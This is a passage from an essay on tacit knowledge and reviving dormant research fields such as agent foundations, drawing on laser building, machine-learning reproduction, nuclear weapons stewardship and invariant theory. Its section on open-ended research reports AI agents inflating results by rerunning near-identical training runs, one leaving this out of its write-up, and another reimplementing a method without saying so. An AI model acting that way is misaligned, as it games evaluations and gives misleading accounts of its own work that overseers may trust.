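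Overly exact information could also mislead builders. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very closely. A laboratory that tried this found the machining impossible. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had made one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that co-operation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

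Collins believed that theoretical work depends on tacit knowledge too, but he conceded that he had chosen a favourable case. The field was new, so few of the scientists had learned its skills as students, and much of the knowledge was built into objects that visitors could see. In surveys, theorists had also seemed unaware of learning much except from formal publications. Collins replied that people often don't know where their knowledge came from, and that even school algebra relies on unwritten rules. A pupil has to know that x means the same thing in chalk as in print, and that it can stand for a different number in the next problem.

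This shows that theorists have tacit knowledge, but not that a competent outsider would lack it. A logician who picks up a paper on tiling agents already knows how to use symbols, and a proof, unlike a laser, is complete on the page. The banister rail is a closer parallel. A stranger can check every line of the theorem about updateless agents and still not know which of its assumptions are harmless, just as the laboratory with the equations did not know that a rough shape would do.

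The study also does not rule out reinvention. A British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser, although the simpler design had apparently not occurred to them. Both laboratories already had capable staff working on the problem, whereas people who come to a dormant programme decades later may have neither capable staff nor work already under way.

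### Reimplementing 255 papers

Machine-learning papers should be easier to work from than accounts of a laser, because an algorithm is a set of instructions that anyone with a computer can try. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, reported his attempts to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He wrote all the code himself without looking at the authors' code. He left out papers by colleagues, advisers and close friends, since knowing how they worked and communicated might have given him an advantage. A paper counted as reproduced if his code confirmed at least three quarters of its claims.

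He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5 per cent. The year of publication made no detectable difference, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to return to an old programme. However, most of the papers dated from after 2000, and some described popular methods that many people had already implemented and explained in lecture notes, aids that are scarcer for a dormant programme.

Among the papers' own features, readability had the strongest relationship with successful reproduction. Raff measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a nearly complete implementation, and he reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. Papers with more equations per page were less likely to be reproduced. So were those he classed as theory, although every paper in the study proposed and tested an algorithm. Neither the number of proofs nor the release of code, which Raff had deliberately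 not read, made a significant difference.

Raff sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He received replies about 26 of the papers and went on to reproduce 22 of those. He reproduced only one of the 24 papers whose authors never replied. Whether authors replied predicted reproduction better than any other single attribute in the study. In the terms used here, a reply turned a small reinvention into a small revival, because Raff now had someone to ask.

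The difference between 85 and 4 per cent doesn't prove that the replies caused the successes. Authors who answer strangers' emails may also write clearer papers and keep their work in better order, so their results might have been easier to reproduce anyway. Raff suggests that a reply may have made him more motivated to continue. Some authors may have kept quiet because they knew something was wrong with their results, though he says he rarely suspected this. He also did all the reproductions himself, and someone with different training might have got stuck on different papers. A cleaner experiment would be to collect answers from every author and give the reproducer a random half of them.

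He reproduced 139 of the other 205 papers, whose authors he never contacted, or about 68 per cent. He presumably wrote to authors mainly when he was stuck, so the 50 papers he wrote about were probably harder than average. For papers like these, the text alone was almost never enough. Even if differences between authors explain most of the gap, being able to ask them could still help a lot.

Raff also doubts that papers divide neatly into reproducible and irreproducible ones. One took him four and a half years, on and off, to reproduce. He suggests estimating how long a given reader with given tools would probably need to reproduce a paper, as medical statisticians estimate how long patients will survive. This is also a better way to think about a dormant programme, because someone may eventually be able to recover all its results, but a new student with a two-year grant may not.

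### Whether the missing knowledge was worth writing down

The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that much tacit knowledge is unwritten only because writing it down was not worth the effort, contrary to those who treat it as mysterious. Writing it down takes time, and a group whose members can easily ask one another in person gains little from doing so.

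Some of Raff's evidence fits this account. The papers he found hardest to read were about three to six pages shorter than the others, which he blamed on page limits and a preference for spending the space on results. He recalled that his failed attempts were due to unclear notation, missing steps, gradients that were not written out, and missing algorithm settings, all of which the authors could have put into words.

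The reply would be good news for a programme about to close. While MIRI's agent foundations team worked together, a memo on a failed repair was of little use to people who had watched the repair fail. Closure makes the memo much more valuable, because it may soon be the only way to pass the lesson on. But the people who would benefit may not arrive for twenty years and can't pay for it now, while those who could write it are busy looking for work, as Demski was in 2024. A funder would therefore have to pay the writers, preferably before they leave. The money should go first to the knowledge that is easiest to write down and hardest to rediscover, such as a list of attempted repairs and why each one failed.

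Experts may not know what to write, a harder problem that the reply does not address. One scientist developing the TEA laser told Collins that he had four theories of how it worked and that they contradicted each other. Paying him more would not have helped him choose the right one. At the Canadian laboratory, someone recognised from experience that another group's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance. People then considered the inductance quite insignificant, so nobody writing instructions would have thought to mention it.

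A journal on scientific instruments later published an unusually detailed article about the laser, which was a more determined attempt to write down how to build it. The article included scale drawings, photographs, instructions for making a special cutting tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to build the laser from it, but first phoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. Because of the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not know how the attempt turned out.

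Cowan and colleagues could answer that a better article would have filled the gap that the call exposed. That is probably true, but the gap came to light only because a reader was about to start cutting metal. Wentworth's student found gaps in much the same way. A closing programme that wants to write down what it knows should also pay a competent outsider to work from the draft while the authors are still there to answer questions, since those questions would show what to add. Even this would not settle how to pass on a group's sense of which results are worth having, because an outsider can ask for the group's verdict on an existing theorem but not on theorems that nobody has proved yet.

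### AI agents as readers

AI reduces the work of using a programme's written record. An agent can read the programme's entire output in an afternoon and then try out what it has read. It needs no salary, has no career to protect, and can be wrong many times with little consequence.

Reproducing computational research is nearly a solved problem for AI agents that have the original code and data. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, agents must use these materials to reproduce published studies by installing the right software, running the code and interpreting the output. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 21.5 per cent in September 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5 per cent in December 2025, according to the online summary *AI R&D Automation*. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, likewise say that models reproduce published research far better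 than they did two years ago.

The London company Inherent built a test called Replica in which an AI agent works from a paper's text alone, which is closer to what Raff did. The test has 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and on AI in science. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one graph of results removed, and has to work out the experiment behind the graph, write the code and obtain a comparable result with limited time and computing power. Inc. Russia reports that Inherent's own agent, Faraday, outscored GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, though it relied on a version of GPT-5.5 to write its code. This is weak evidence about which agent is best, because Inherent designed the test. Inherent used other people's finished papers to try to teach Faraday what its staff call research taste, rewarding it for sensible experimental design as well as for the right answer.

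If this works, the record may contain more of a field's judgement than any single reader can extract from it, because each paper shows a choice of what to try next, even if no author explains it. But machine learning has thousands of papers to learn from, while agent foundations has perhaps a few hundred papers and posts, and most of its abandoned attempts are missing.

Agents could fill many of the gaps on Raff's list by trial and error. If an author forgot to give a setting, an agent can try two hundred values overnight and keep the one that matches the published result. This makes much relational knowledge easy to rediscover, but only if there is a published result to match. In theoretical work, the equivalent gap is a missing step in a proof, and current models are very good at supplying those.

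*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 was given the text of a recent paper on training language models and failed to match the method's performance. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training, but they also failed to match it. Astra did best, by partly reimplementing the method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it too, but gave up after several poor results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea remains a bottleneck, even when someone else has supplied it. An archive of working code or computer-checkable proofs therefore looks like a safer way to preserve research for future AI systems than prose.

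### Open-ended research

Epoch had designed the experiment to test whether an AI agent could do the harder task of discovering a training method as good as the paper's without having seen it. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

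OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its technique made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent after allowing for that. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. That result may understate what Fable could do, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues point out.

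Both agents also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results, and Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up. Owen and Bye had to check everything by hand, which they could do because they knew the subject. Someone using such agents to restart a dormant programme might lack that knowledge and believe the write-ups.

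Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the papers' human authors to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running Claude, and additional computing power for experiments.

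The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question on this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six.

The agents' first ideas were good, and both reviewers said the ideas resembled their own early approaches to the problem. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, got poor results, and dropped them for less ambitious ones. In the second project, the agent considered six approaches and abandoned all of them within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since failing to find a signal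 a few times does not show that none exists.

This mistake would be particularly damaging in a revival, because much of the inherited record describes things that did not work. A newcomer has to judge whether an earlier researcher abandoned an idea because it could not work or because they tested it badly, ran out of money or lost interest. An agent that gives up its own good ideas on thin evidence may be just as ready to accept someone else's reasons for giving up.

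The agents' own reviewing software found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. They had the relevant criticism in writing but lacked a sense of which parts mattered, much like the laboratory that had the electrode equations.

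Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team add that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced the design. However, a second run of the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same failures, and the team published its reviews so that others could disagree.

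These results may also go out of date quickly. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) cites estimates by the evaluator METR of the length of task at which AI fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length rose from 40 minutes in 2024 to about 12 hours in 2026. But this progress on well-defined tasks has not removed the weakness so far. In November 2026, Epoch tried six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

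### Framing questions and judging answers

After their first seminar, AFFINE's organisers predicted that AI would improve fastest at research where the problem is already well framed and there is a clear way to check an answer. They quoted Demski's impression that Claude 4.8 had passed a tipping point and let him keep making progress in a new way. But they thought that AI would lag at finding the right question, and that people cannot easily evaluate intellectual work they could not do themselves. Progress on alignment would then depend on the few people who understand the problem. A dormant programme has lost those people, so if AFFINE is right, better AI would not be enough to restart it. The organisers have an interest in this conclusion because their seminar trains people to frame questions.

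Several results support the first part of the prediction. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up the same training program. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. A forum post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, reports that Fable also set a record in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Earlier models had mostly made small adjustments to existing entries.

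But a clear target is evidently not enough. Epoch's agents had a number to improve and a baseline to beat, and still found almost nothing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, on the company's own research tasks, agents succeeded alone in 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of jobs writing code to run finished models. Framing doesn't explain the difference, since writing that code is also a fairly well-defined task.

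The second part, finding questions, has been tested much less. People wrote the question in both of the open-ended experiments. OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), but that may be because researchers preferred to keep that work for themselves. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), an account of OpenAI's November report, describes researchers' views of more recent work. Researchers working on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, one such researcher credited OpenAI's coding agent with spotting key insights, and another had an idea that began to work well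 only after the agent suggested a change. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long, while others complained that agents still lacked research taste.

So the evidence is stronger for a shortage of judgement than for a shortage of questions. Given a question, the agents in the shadow evaluations came up with the ideas experts would have had, but they could not tell when a negative result was convincing or when a paper was good enough.

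AI's record in mathematics is the best reason to think that losing tacit knowledge may matter less than it seems. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. The problem is to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that a particular arrangement was essentially the best. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that the model succeeded by looking for a better arrangement, contrary to what most people expected, and mentions a suggestion that Erdős's authority had misdirected mathematicians. tsvibt hoped that newcomers would benefit in this way from deferring less to their predecessors. The model had no mentor in the usual sense, but it solved a problem that people with the tacit knowledge had not.

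thezvi mentions in *AI #190* that OpenAI went on to release solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems in the autumn. If a dormant programme has left precisely stated open problems, solving them may no longer require a living specialist.

Agent foundations has some problems like that. A newcomer could ask an AI whether a given rule for accepting successors accepts everything, and would very probably get a correct proof. That would replace part of what a mentor does. But Erdős's problem fits in one sentence and mathematicians already agreed on what would count as an answer, whereas the tiling-agents problem has no agreed final statement. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, could confirm that an AI's theorem about trust between agents follows from its definitions, but not that its definition of trust captures what makes a successor safe. Someone with a powerful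 theorem prover but without the judgement that Demski and colleagues applied to their own theorems might repeatedly and wrongly declare the problem solved.

A powerful theorem prover also makes it easier to have a proof without understanding it. According to The Intrinsic Perspective, people had to rewrite the model's proof about Erdős's problem to make it clear and bring it up to standard. They presumably came to understand it as they rewrote it, but an author in a hurry could skip that step and publish a correct proof.

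Until recently, a correct proof was good evidence that at least one person understood it. Conferences and journals could ask for separate evidence of understanding, perhaps a video in which an author explains the work. The video would be imperfect evidence, since an author could rehearse a script written by AI and reviewers couldn't ask follow-up questions. Whether anyone understood a proof also matters to people who later work from the written record. Newcomers who revive a programme of the 2010s can assume that the author of each theorem once knew why it was interesting, and may be able to ask. If researchers let AI write papers they don't understand, some theorems of the late 2020s will have no author who can explain why they are interesting, even while everyone involved is still alive and employed.

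Nobody knows how far an AI could get with the papers on agent foundations, but this could be tested. Demski or another surviving member could hold back a new result, give an AI agent the published record and the question the result answers, and mark the agent's answer, as the authors did for Kirgis and colleagues. A logician new to the field could attempt the same question with and without the agent's help. The result would have to be unpublished because newer models might otherwise reproduce it from their training data, as GPT-6 Astra did in Epoch's test. The examiner would also have to be someone who can still judge work by the programme's standards, so the experiment is possible only while such people can be reached.

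## Nuclear weapons design: a detailed study of expertise at risk of lapsing

American nuclear weapons designers have faced a similar deadline since 1992, when the United States stopped testing. Those who learned their trade from full tests are retiring, and soon none will be left to check a successor's judgement against that experience. The government has spent billions of dollars a year to keep the expertise alive, and sociologists and anthropologists have spent decades interviewing the designers and working alongside them.

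### The argument for uninvention

People often say that nobody can uninvent the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that in a qualified sense somebody could. Textbook physics would survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But if design stopped for perhaps two generations and nobody trained new designers, their tacit knowledge would die with them. A later government might have every drawing and still face reinvention, not copying. (Others have since borrowed the word "uninvention" for what might happen to a very long mathematical proof.)

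The article takes no position on whether disarmament is desirable. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version published the same year, did take one, so its authors had some reason to hope their argument was right. The article still carefully lists the evidence against it.

MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*. The article's evidence begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once someone else had produced the nuclear material. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought in 1942 that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within about three years the laboratory had around 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering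 tasks that the physicists had expected to be trivial.

So knowing the physics was not enough. The missing knowledge may not have been tacit, though, since it could have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy or engineering that the physicists had never studied. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this, and rely more on what later designers told them.

### What designers meant by judgement

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, mostly at the rival American laboratories Los Alamos and Livermore. By the 1980s the designers had programs of up to a million lines, based on well-established physics and run on some of the world's fastest computers. If explicit knowledge could replace designers in any field, it should have done so in nuclear weapons design.

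The designers said that computer programs could not replace their judgement, by which they meant a feel for which parts of a program to trust and which changes to a weapon mattered. One estimated that the programs accounted for at most 95 per cent of the relevant physical phenomena, and sometimes only 50 per cent. Designers considered a forecast within 25 per cent of an explosion's measured size pretty good, and sometimes a program gave the right answer without anyone knowing why. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic".

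A newcomer who already knew the relevant physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Estimates of how many good designers the country had in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy, and one interviewee put the historical peak at eighty. Senior designers passed on their judgement by working with junior ones and reviewing their proposals. Perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full test, and one designer had seen colleagues cry over how their proposals were received.

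Many of the designers opposed a ban on testing, which gave them a reason to exaggerate how much their work depended on skills that only tests could maintain. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. These groups had the least to gain from agreeing, so the testimony is much more credible, at least for the sophisticated weapons that most of the interviewees had worked on. Older and simpler designs left more room for error, and may not have needed ten years of training.

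An earlier pause in testing gives some evidence of what happens when designers can't check their calculations against tests. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years from 1958. Some senior people left, and those who stayed increasingly trusted their calculations. One veteran recalled that young people "really believe them if the old timers have left". After the moratorium, a test showed that the designers had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in the stockpile. Three years is too short for a profession to forget much, but the laboratories were more immediately harmed by having fewer people who knew when to distrust a result.

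### Countries that already knew it could be done

According to the dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected, no country that had documents to work from built a bomb much faster than the Americans did, which suggests that documents alone are not enough.

| Programme | Began | First test | Had people from an earlier design effort | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
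| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No known attempt |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No known attempt |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow. When the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for seventy people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat the same calculations and experiments.

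Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, which was better than having documents. Some of them helped to write a manual from memory so that Britain would not have to repeat the American work. In the terms used here, the British project was close to a revival, yet it took a year longer than the Soviet reinvention. The veterans knew what the finished bomb should be like, but none of them had taken part in every stage of making it. Britain also had less money for the project, and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff. The team had hoped to copy the American design but ended up changing it twice.

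MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that these durations are poor measures of tacit knowledge. Each country had to produce its own nuclear material, which was usually the larger and more expensive job, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken.

Livermore, founded in 1952, avoids this problem because it could draw on the American supply. Its cleared staff could also read what Los Alamos had written, although bad relations between the two laboratories made it harder to learn in person. Its first two tests failed embarrassingly and its third was disappointing. Livermore had deliberately tried something different from what Los Alamos had done, and new ideas often fail, so these results are weaker evidence for the importance of personal contact than failed attempts to repeat Los Alamos's work would have been. The foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded at their first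 test, which counts seriously against any claim that the knowledge could not be passed on without personal contact.

Iraq tried later, when a government could buy much of the equipment that earlier programmes had needed to invent. Its scientists had plenty of money and searched the published literature thoroughly, but they had not built a weapon when war interrupted them in 1991. Inspectors identified a shortage of skilled people as a central weakness. That shortage only partly explains the failure, because an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also forced the programme on to a harder route.

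### Why a second attempt is easier

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their argument in ways that matter for any dormant field, mainly by noting that later teams know success is possible. This doesn't teach them how to do the work, but it gives them a reason to persist, just as a child who has seen an older sister ride a bicycle keeps trying after a fall. The Soviet government was not convinced that a bomb was worth a huge effort until the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. Britain's success in 1952 similarly undermined a belief in France that only a superpower could build one.

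Later teams also knew which approaches had worked, so they had fewer to try. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three made the step faster than the Americans had. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were more confident about calculating the thermonuclear part of a weapon from explicit knowledge. Tacit knowledge may therefore matter most in getting a field started.

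Related skills can also survive elsewhere. A country with civil nuclear power trains people who know part of what a weapons designer knows, even if it has never had a weapons programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi also could not rule out that a newcomer with modest aims might find a simpler path than the one earlier teams followed.

After these concessions, "uninvention" is a dramatic name for the fairly modest claim that losing tacit knowledge would make a second attempt slow and expensive. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, gives this loss a similarly limited role, as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with changes to its materials, its institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons.

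### After the last test

The last American nuclear test took place on 23 September 1992. The laboratories' leaders had long insisted that they could not vouch for ageing weapons without tests. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson describes how they changed their minds. In May 1993, the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, summoned the laboratory directors to Washington to debate the question in front of her with three physicists who favoured a test ban. The meeting went badly for the directors, and on the second afternoon one of them offered to keep the stockpile reliable without tests if the laboratories got the same resources as before.

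The resulting programme, called stockpile stewardship, began with $4.5 billion a year, and its annual budget had passed $8 billion by about 2015. It paid for supercomputers, a giant laser and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. These were meant to give designers new data and new ways to exercise their judgement. Ray Kidder, a Livermore veteran who had broken ranks by saying that testing could end, preferred the simpler approach of replacing old weapons with exact copies of proven ones. That would have required less of future designers, who under stewardship have to decide whether each small change is acceptable.

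When nuclear testing stopped, Los Alamos lost its main experiment and also its usual way of training people, and the training was hard to replace. In *Representing Time*, an anthropologist's study of the laboratory, McNamara (2002) explains that a test took between six months and five years to prepare and that preparations overlapped, so another was always coming. Newcomers learned by taking part, and took on more responsibility as they went. A complicated test could involve hundreds of people, and no single person understood all of it.

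McNamara reports in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) that Los Alamos was also losing staff, hiring about 115 scientists and engineers between 1993 and 1996 while more than 400 left. An engineer whose office was full of souvenirs from old tests asked her how you save a dying culture. Some departures took much more experience than others. Fialka notes in *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* (2000) that the designer John Richter had 42 tested warheads to his name when he retired in about 1997, compared with 45 for China's entire programme.

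The laboratories tried to preserve the knowledge by archiving documents and objects, interviewing experts, and setting up formal courses. By 1995, scientists in New Mexico and California were compiling material that the Los Angeles Times (1995) compared to medieval weapons manuscripts. McNamara thinks such projects mistake knowledge for a commodity that one person can hand over and another can store. A commission set up by Congress also complained in the late 1990s that the Department of Energy had no comprehensive plan for preserving knowledge and replacing its experts.

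Even so, by 2006 she found the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy" and more stable than MacKenzie and Spinardi had imagined. Schwitters, writing a generation after the last test, says the stockpile is assessed every year and meets its requirements. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) is still working on the problem, and devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves, protects and teaches what it knows.

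This is good evidence that a well-funded institution can survive the loss of its central practice, but weaker evidence that judgement has survived, because the people who assess the weapons are the people whose judgement is in doubt. One senior designer asked McNamara who would certify the experts now that tests no longer did. Another told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a computer program was like a drunk driver who wrongly believes his judgement is excellent. The giant laser's results gave some grounds for worry, since in 2012 its experiments were producing less energy than the programs had predicted. It reached its main goal only in December 2022, ten years later than a former director had expected.

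Scheber (2025), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Washington think tank, says that some critical design skills have atrophied, the laboratories depend too heavily on simulation, and new warhead projects are needed to train a new generation. These conclusions suit people who want new warheads for other reasons, but they are also what the apprenticeship evidence would lead us to expect.

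MacKenzie and Spinardi asked what would happen if design stopped and nobody trained successors. None of this tests their argument directly, because the United States has spent billions of dollars every year to make sure successors are trained.

### Three generations, and the gaps between groups

Gusterson (2005) describes a slower kind of decline that can happen while a field still has money and students. He compares three generations of weapons scientists. The first invented the weapons, the second refined them through regular tests, and the third looks after devices it cannot test. With each generation, training became longer and more formal, and the advances became smaller. Gusterson calls this "involution", a term that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz popularised in a study of Javanese rice farming, where more labour kept going into the same fields for little extra return per person.

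For the third generation, replacing one glue in an old weapon can be an alarming decision. They also have to apply modern physics to test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had lain in filing cabinets for decades. They may be very able, but they are learning to curate old weapons and data. Some of the change came before the ban, since MacKenzie and Spinardi had already met people who found design work in the 1980s routine and even dull, perhaps because the field had answered most of its interesting questions. Whatever the cause, counting staff and students would not reveal the change.

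Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argues that tacit knowledge in a large technical project also arises in dealings between groups, which the usual picture leaves out. MacKenzie and Spinardi mostly looked for it among small groups of designers. When one group hands an object to another, the accompanying documents never describe it completely, so the two groups have to work out together what matters.

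In one example from MacKenzie and Spinardi's own interviews, factories often found a small nick or scratch on a component and could not tell whether it was harmless. They sent reports to the weapon's designers, and in the late 1980s designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these a month for each type of weapon. A decision required both the factory's knowledge of how its parts usually came out and the designers' knowledge of what the weapon could tolerate. If Sims is right, a laboratory could keep every designer and still lose knowledge when a factory closes or a supplier changes.

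### Fogbank

This happened with Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government had made the material in the 1980s and needed more in the 2000s to refurbish the warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that engineers at the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tried repeatedly over several years but could not reproduce it.

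In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that production had run into trouble because the responsible agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, had kept few records of the process and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007 and arrived a year late. The agency spent $69 million on the production problems.

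Not everyone blamed lost knowledge. An agency spokesman denied that it had lost crucial skills. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the auditors had found terrible management, not a lack of expertise, and the Arms Control Association listed an unrealistic timetable, disputes over safety procedures and poor oversight among the causes. GAO did find that the agency had a plan to limit the risk but failed to carry it out. The two explanations are compatible, since missing knowledge created the risk and bad management let it delay the warheads. The $69 million therefore can't be attributed to lost knowledge alone.

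The agency did recover the process, and Los Alamos published an account called "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The original process had depended on an impurity in one of the raw materials, and the modern process removed it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* summed up the account's lesson as "It's the impurity, stupid!" Fuller records would have helped, but nobody in the 1980s had realised that the impurity mattered, so even a retired worker with a perfect memory could not have supplied that fact. It was likely to emerge only through continued production or a patient investigation after production failed.

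Nuclear Watch, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, concluded that the agency had only needed to give the problem some emphasis. It also noted that people had cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to design new warheads. Both opponents and supporters of new warheads could use the story to argue their case, but neither side disputes that the agency recovered the ability to make Fogbank.

### What carries over to a theoretical programme

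Agent foundations involves no manufacturing, so it is unlikely to suffer a loss like Fogbank. A theorem can depend on an assumption its author never noticed, but a careful reader or a proof-checking program can find that assumption in the text. The field also has no equivalent for most of what weapons designers and factories settled between them. The closest thing is probably a conversation in which an outsider asks a theorist what a term means.

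The British scientists had to leave their written records at Los Alamos, and American designers may discuss much of their work only with people who have a security clearance. Alignment researchers face no such secrecy law. MIRI chose its own policy of private research and could reverse it at any time.

The weapons laboratories could lose a senior designer and still have dozens left, along with thousands of other staff. Agent foundations has no such reserve of people. Stewardship's first annual budget was roughly 600 to 800 times MIRI's total annual spending. If agent foundations theorists need anything like the five to ten years that a weapons designer needed, a month-long seminar can only begin their apprenticeship.

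A revived alignment programme would also mostly lack the biggest advantage of a second attempt, which is knowing that success is possible. Everyone who tried to build a bomb after 1945 knew this, but nobody knows whether the tiling-agents problem has a satisfying solution, and newcomers will read that its former sponsors lost hope in the work. Smaller successes may still encourage people, as Hiroshima encouraged Soviet officials. Anyone who takes up logical induction, for example, already knows that the method works in principle. Departments of logic, economics and computer science may also preserve some of the necessary skills, as the nuclear power industry does for weapons.

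Finally, weapons designers had an agreed test, so they argued about why a device had failed but seldom about whether it had. Agent foundations has never had a comparable test. Its main check on people's judgement has always been other, more experienced people, which is roughly the position the weapons laboratories entered when nuclear testing stopped in 1992. Tests corrected the designers of the early 1960s when they had grown too sure of their calculations, but a newcomer to agent foundations who is too sure of a theorem about trustworthy successors will need another researcher to correct them.

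## Histories of lapsed fields: invariant theory, finite simple groups and neural networks

Mathematicians have always relied on one another for that kind of correction, and some branches of mathematics have lost the people who could give it. Two of them, invariant theory and the study of finite simple groups, are closer to alignment theory than weapons design is, as is early research on neural networks. Researchers in all three fields published most of their work openly.

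### Invariant theory

Invariant theory studied quantities, calculated from a polynomial's coefficients, that do not change when combinations of new variables replace the original ones. For example, the b² − 4ac of school algebra stays the same for ax² + bxy + cy² under any linear change of x and y that preserves area.

Arthur Cayley and James Joseph Sylvester built up invariant theory in Britain from the 1840s, and Alfred Clebsch and Paul Gordan later led it in Germany. They used long calculations to look for a finite list of basic invariants for each kind of polynomial, from which they could construct all the others. In 1868 Gordan proved that such a list always exists for polynomials in two variables, and his proof showed how to find it. Nobody proved anything so general for more variables until 1890, when David Hilbert showed that a finite list always exists, though his proof did not show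 how to find it. In 1893 he added a method that could find it in principle, then moved on to other subjects.

In *The Death of a Mathematical Theory* (1966), the sociologist Charles Fisher argued that invariant theory died because its specialists failed to recruit students who would go on to teach it. He developed this argument in a second paper on the careers of the last invariant theorists. The usual explanation is that Hilbert ended the field by answering its main question, but Fisher pointed out that mathematicians went on publishing about invariants for decades, and that people credited Hilbert with ending the field only in retrospect.

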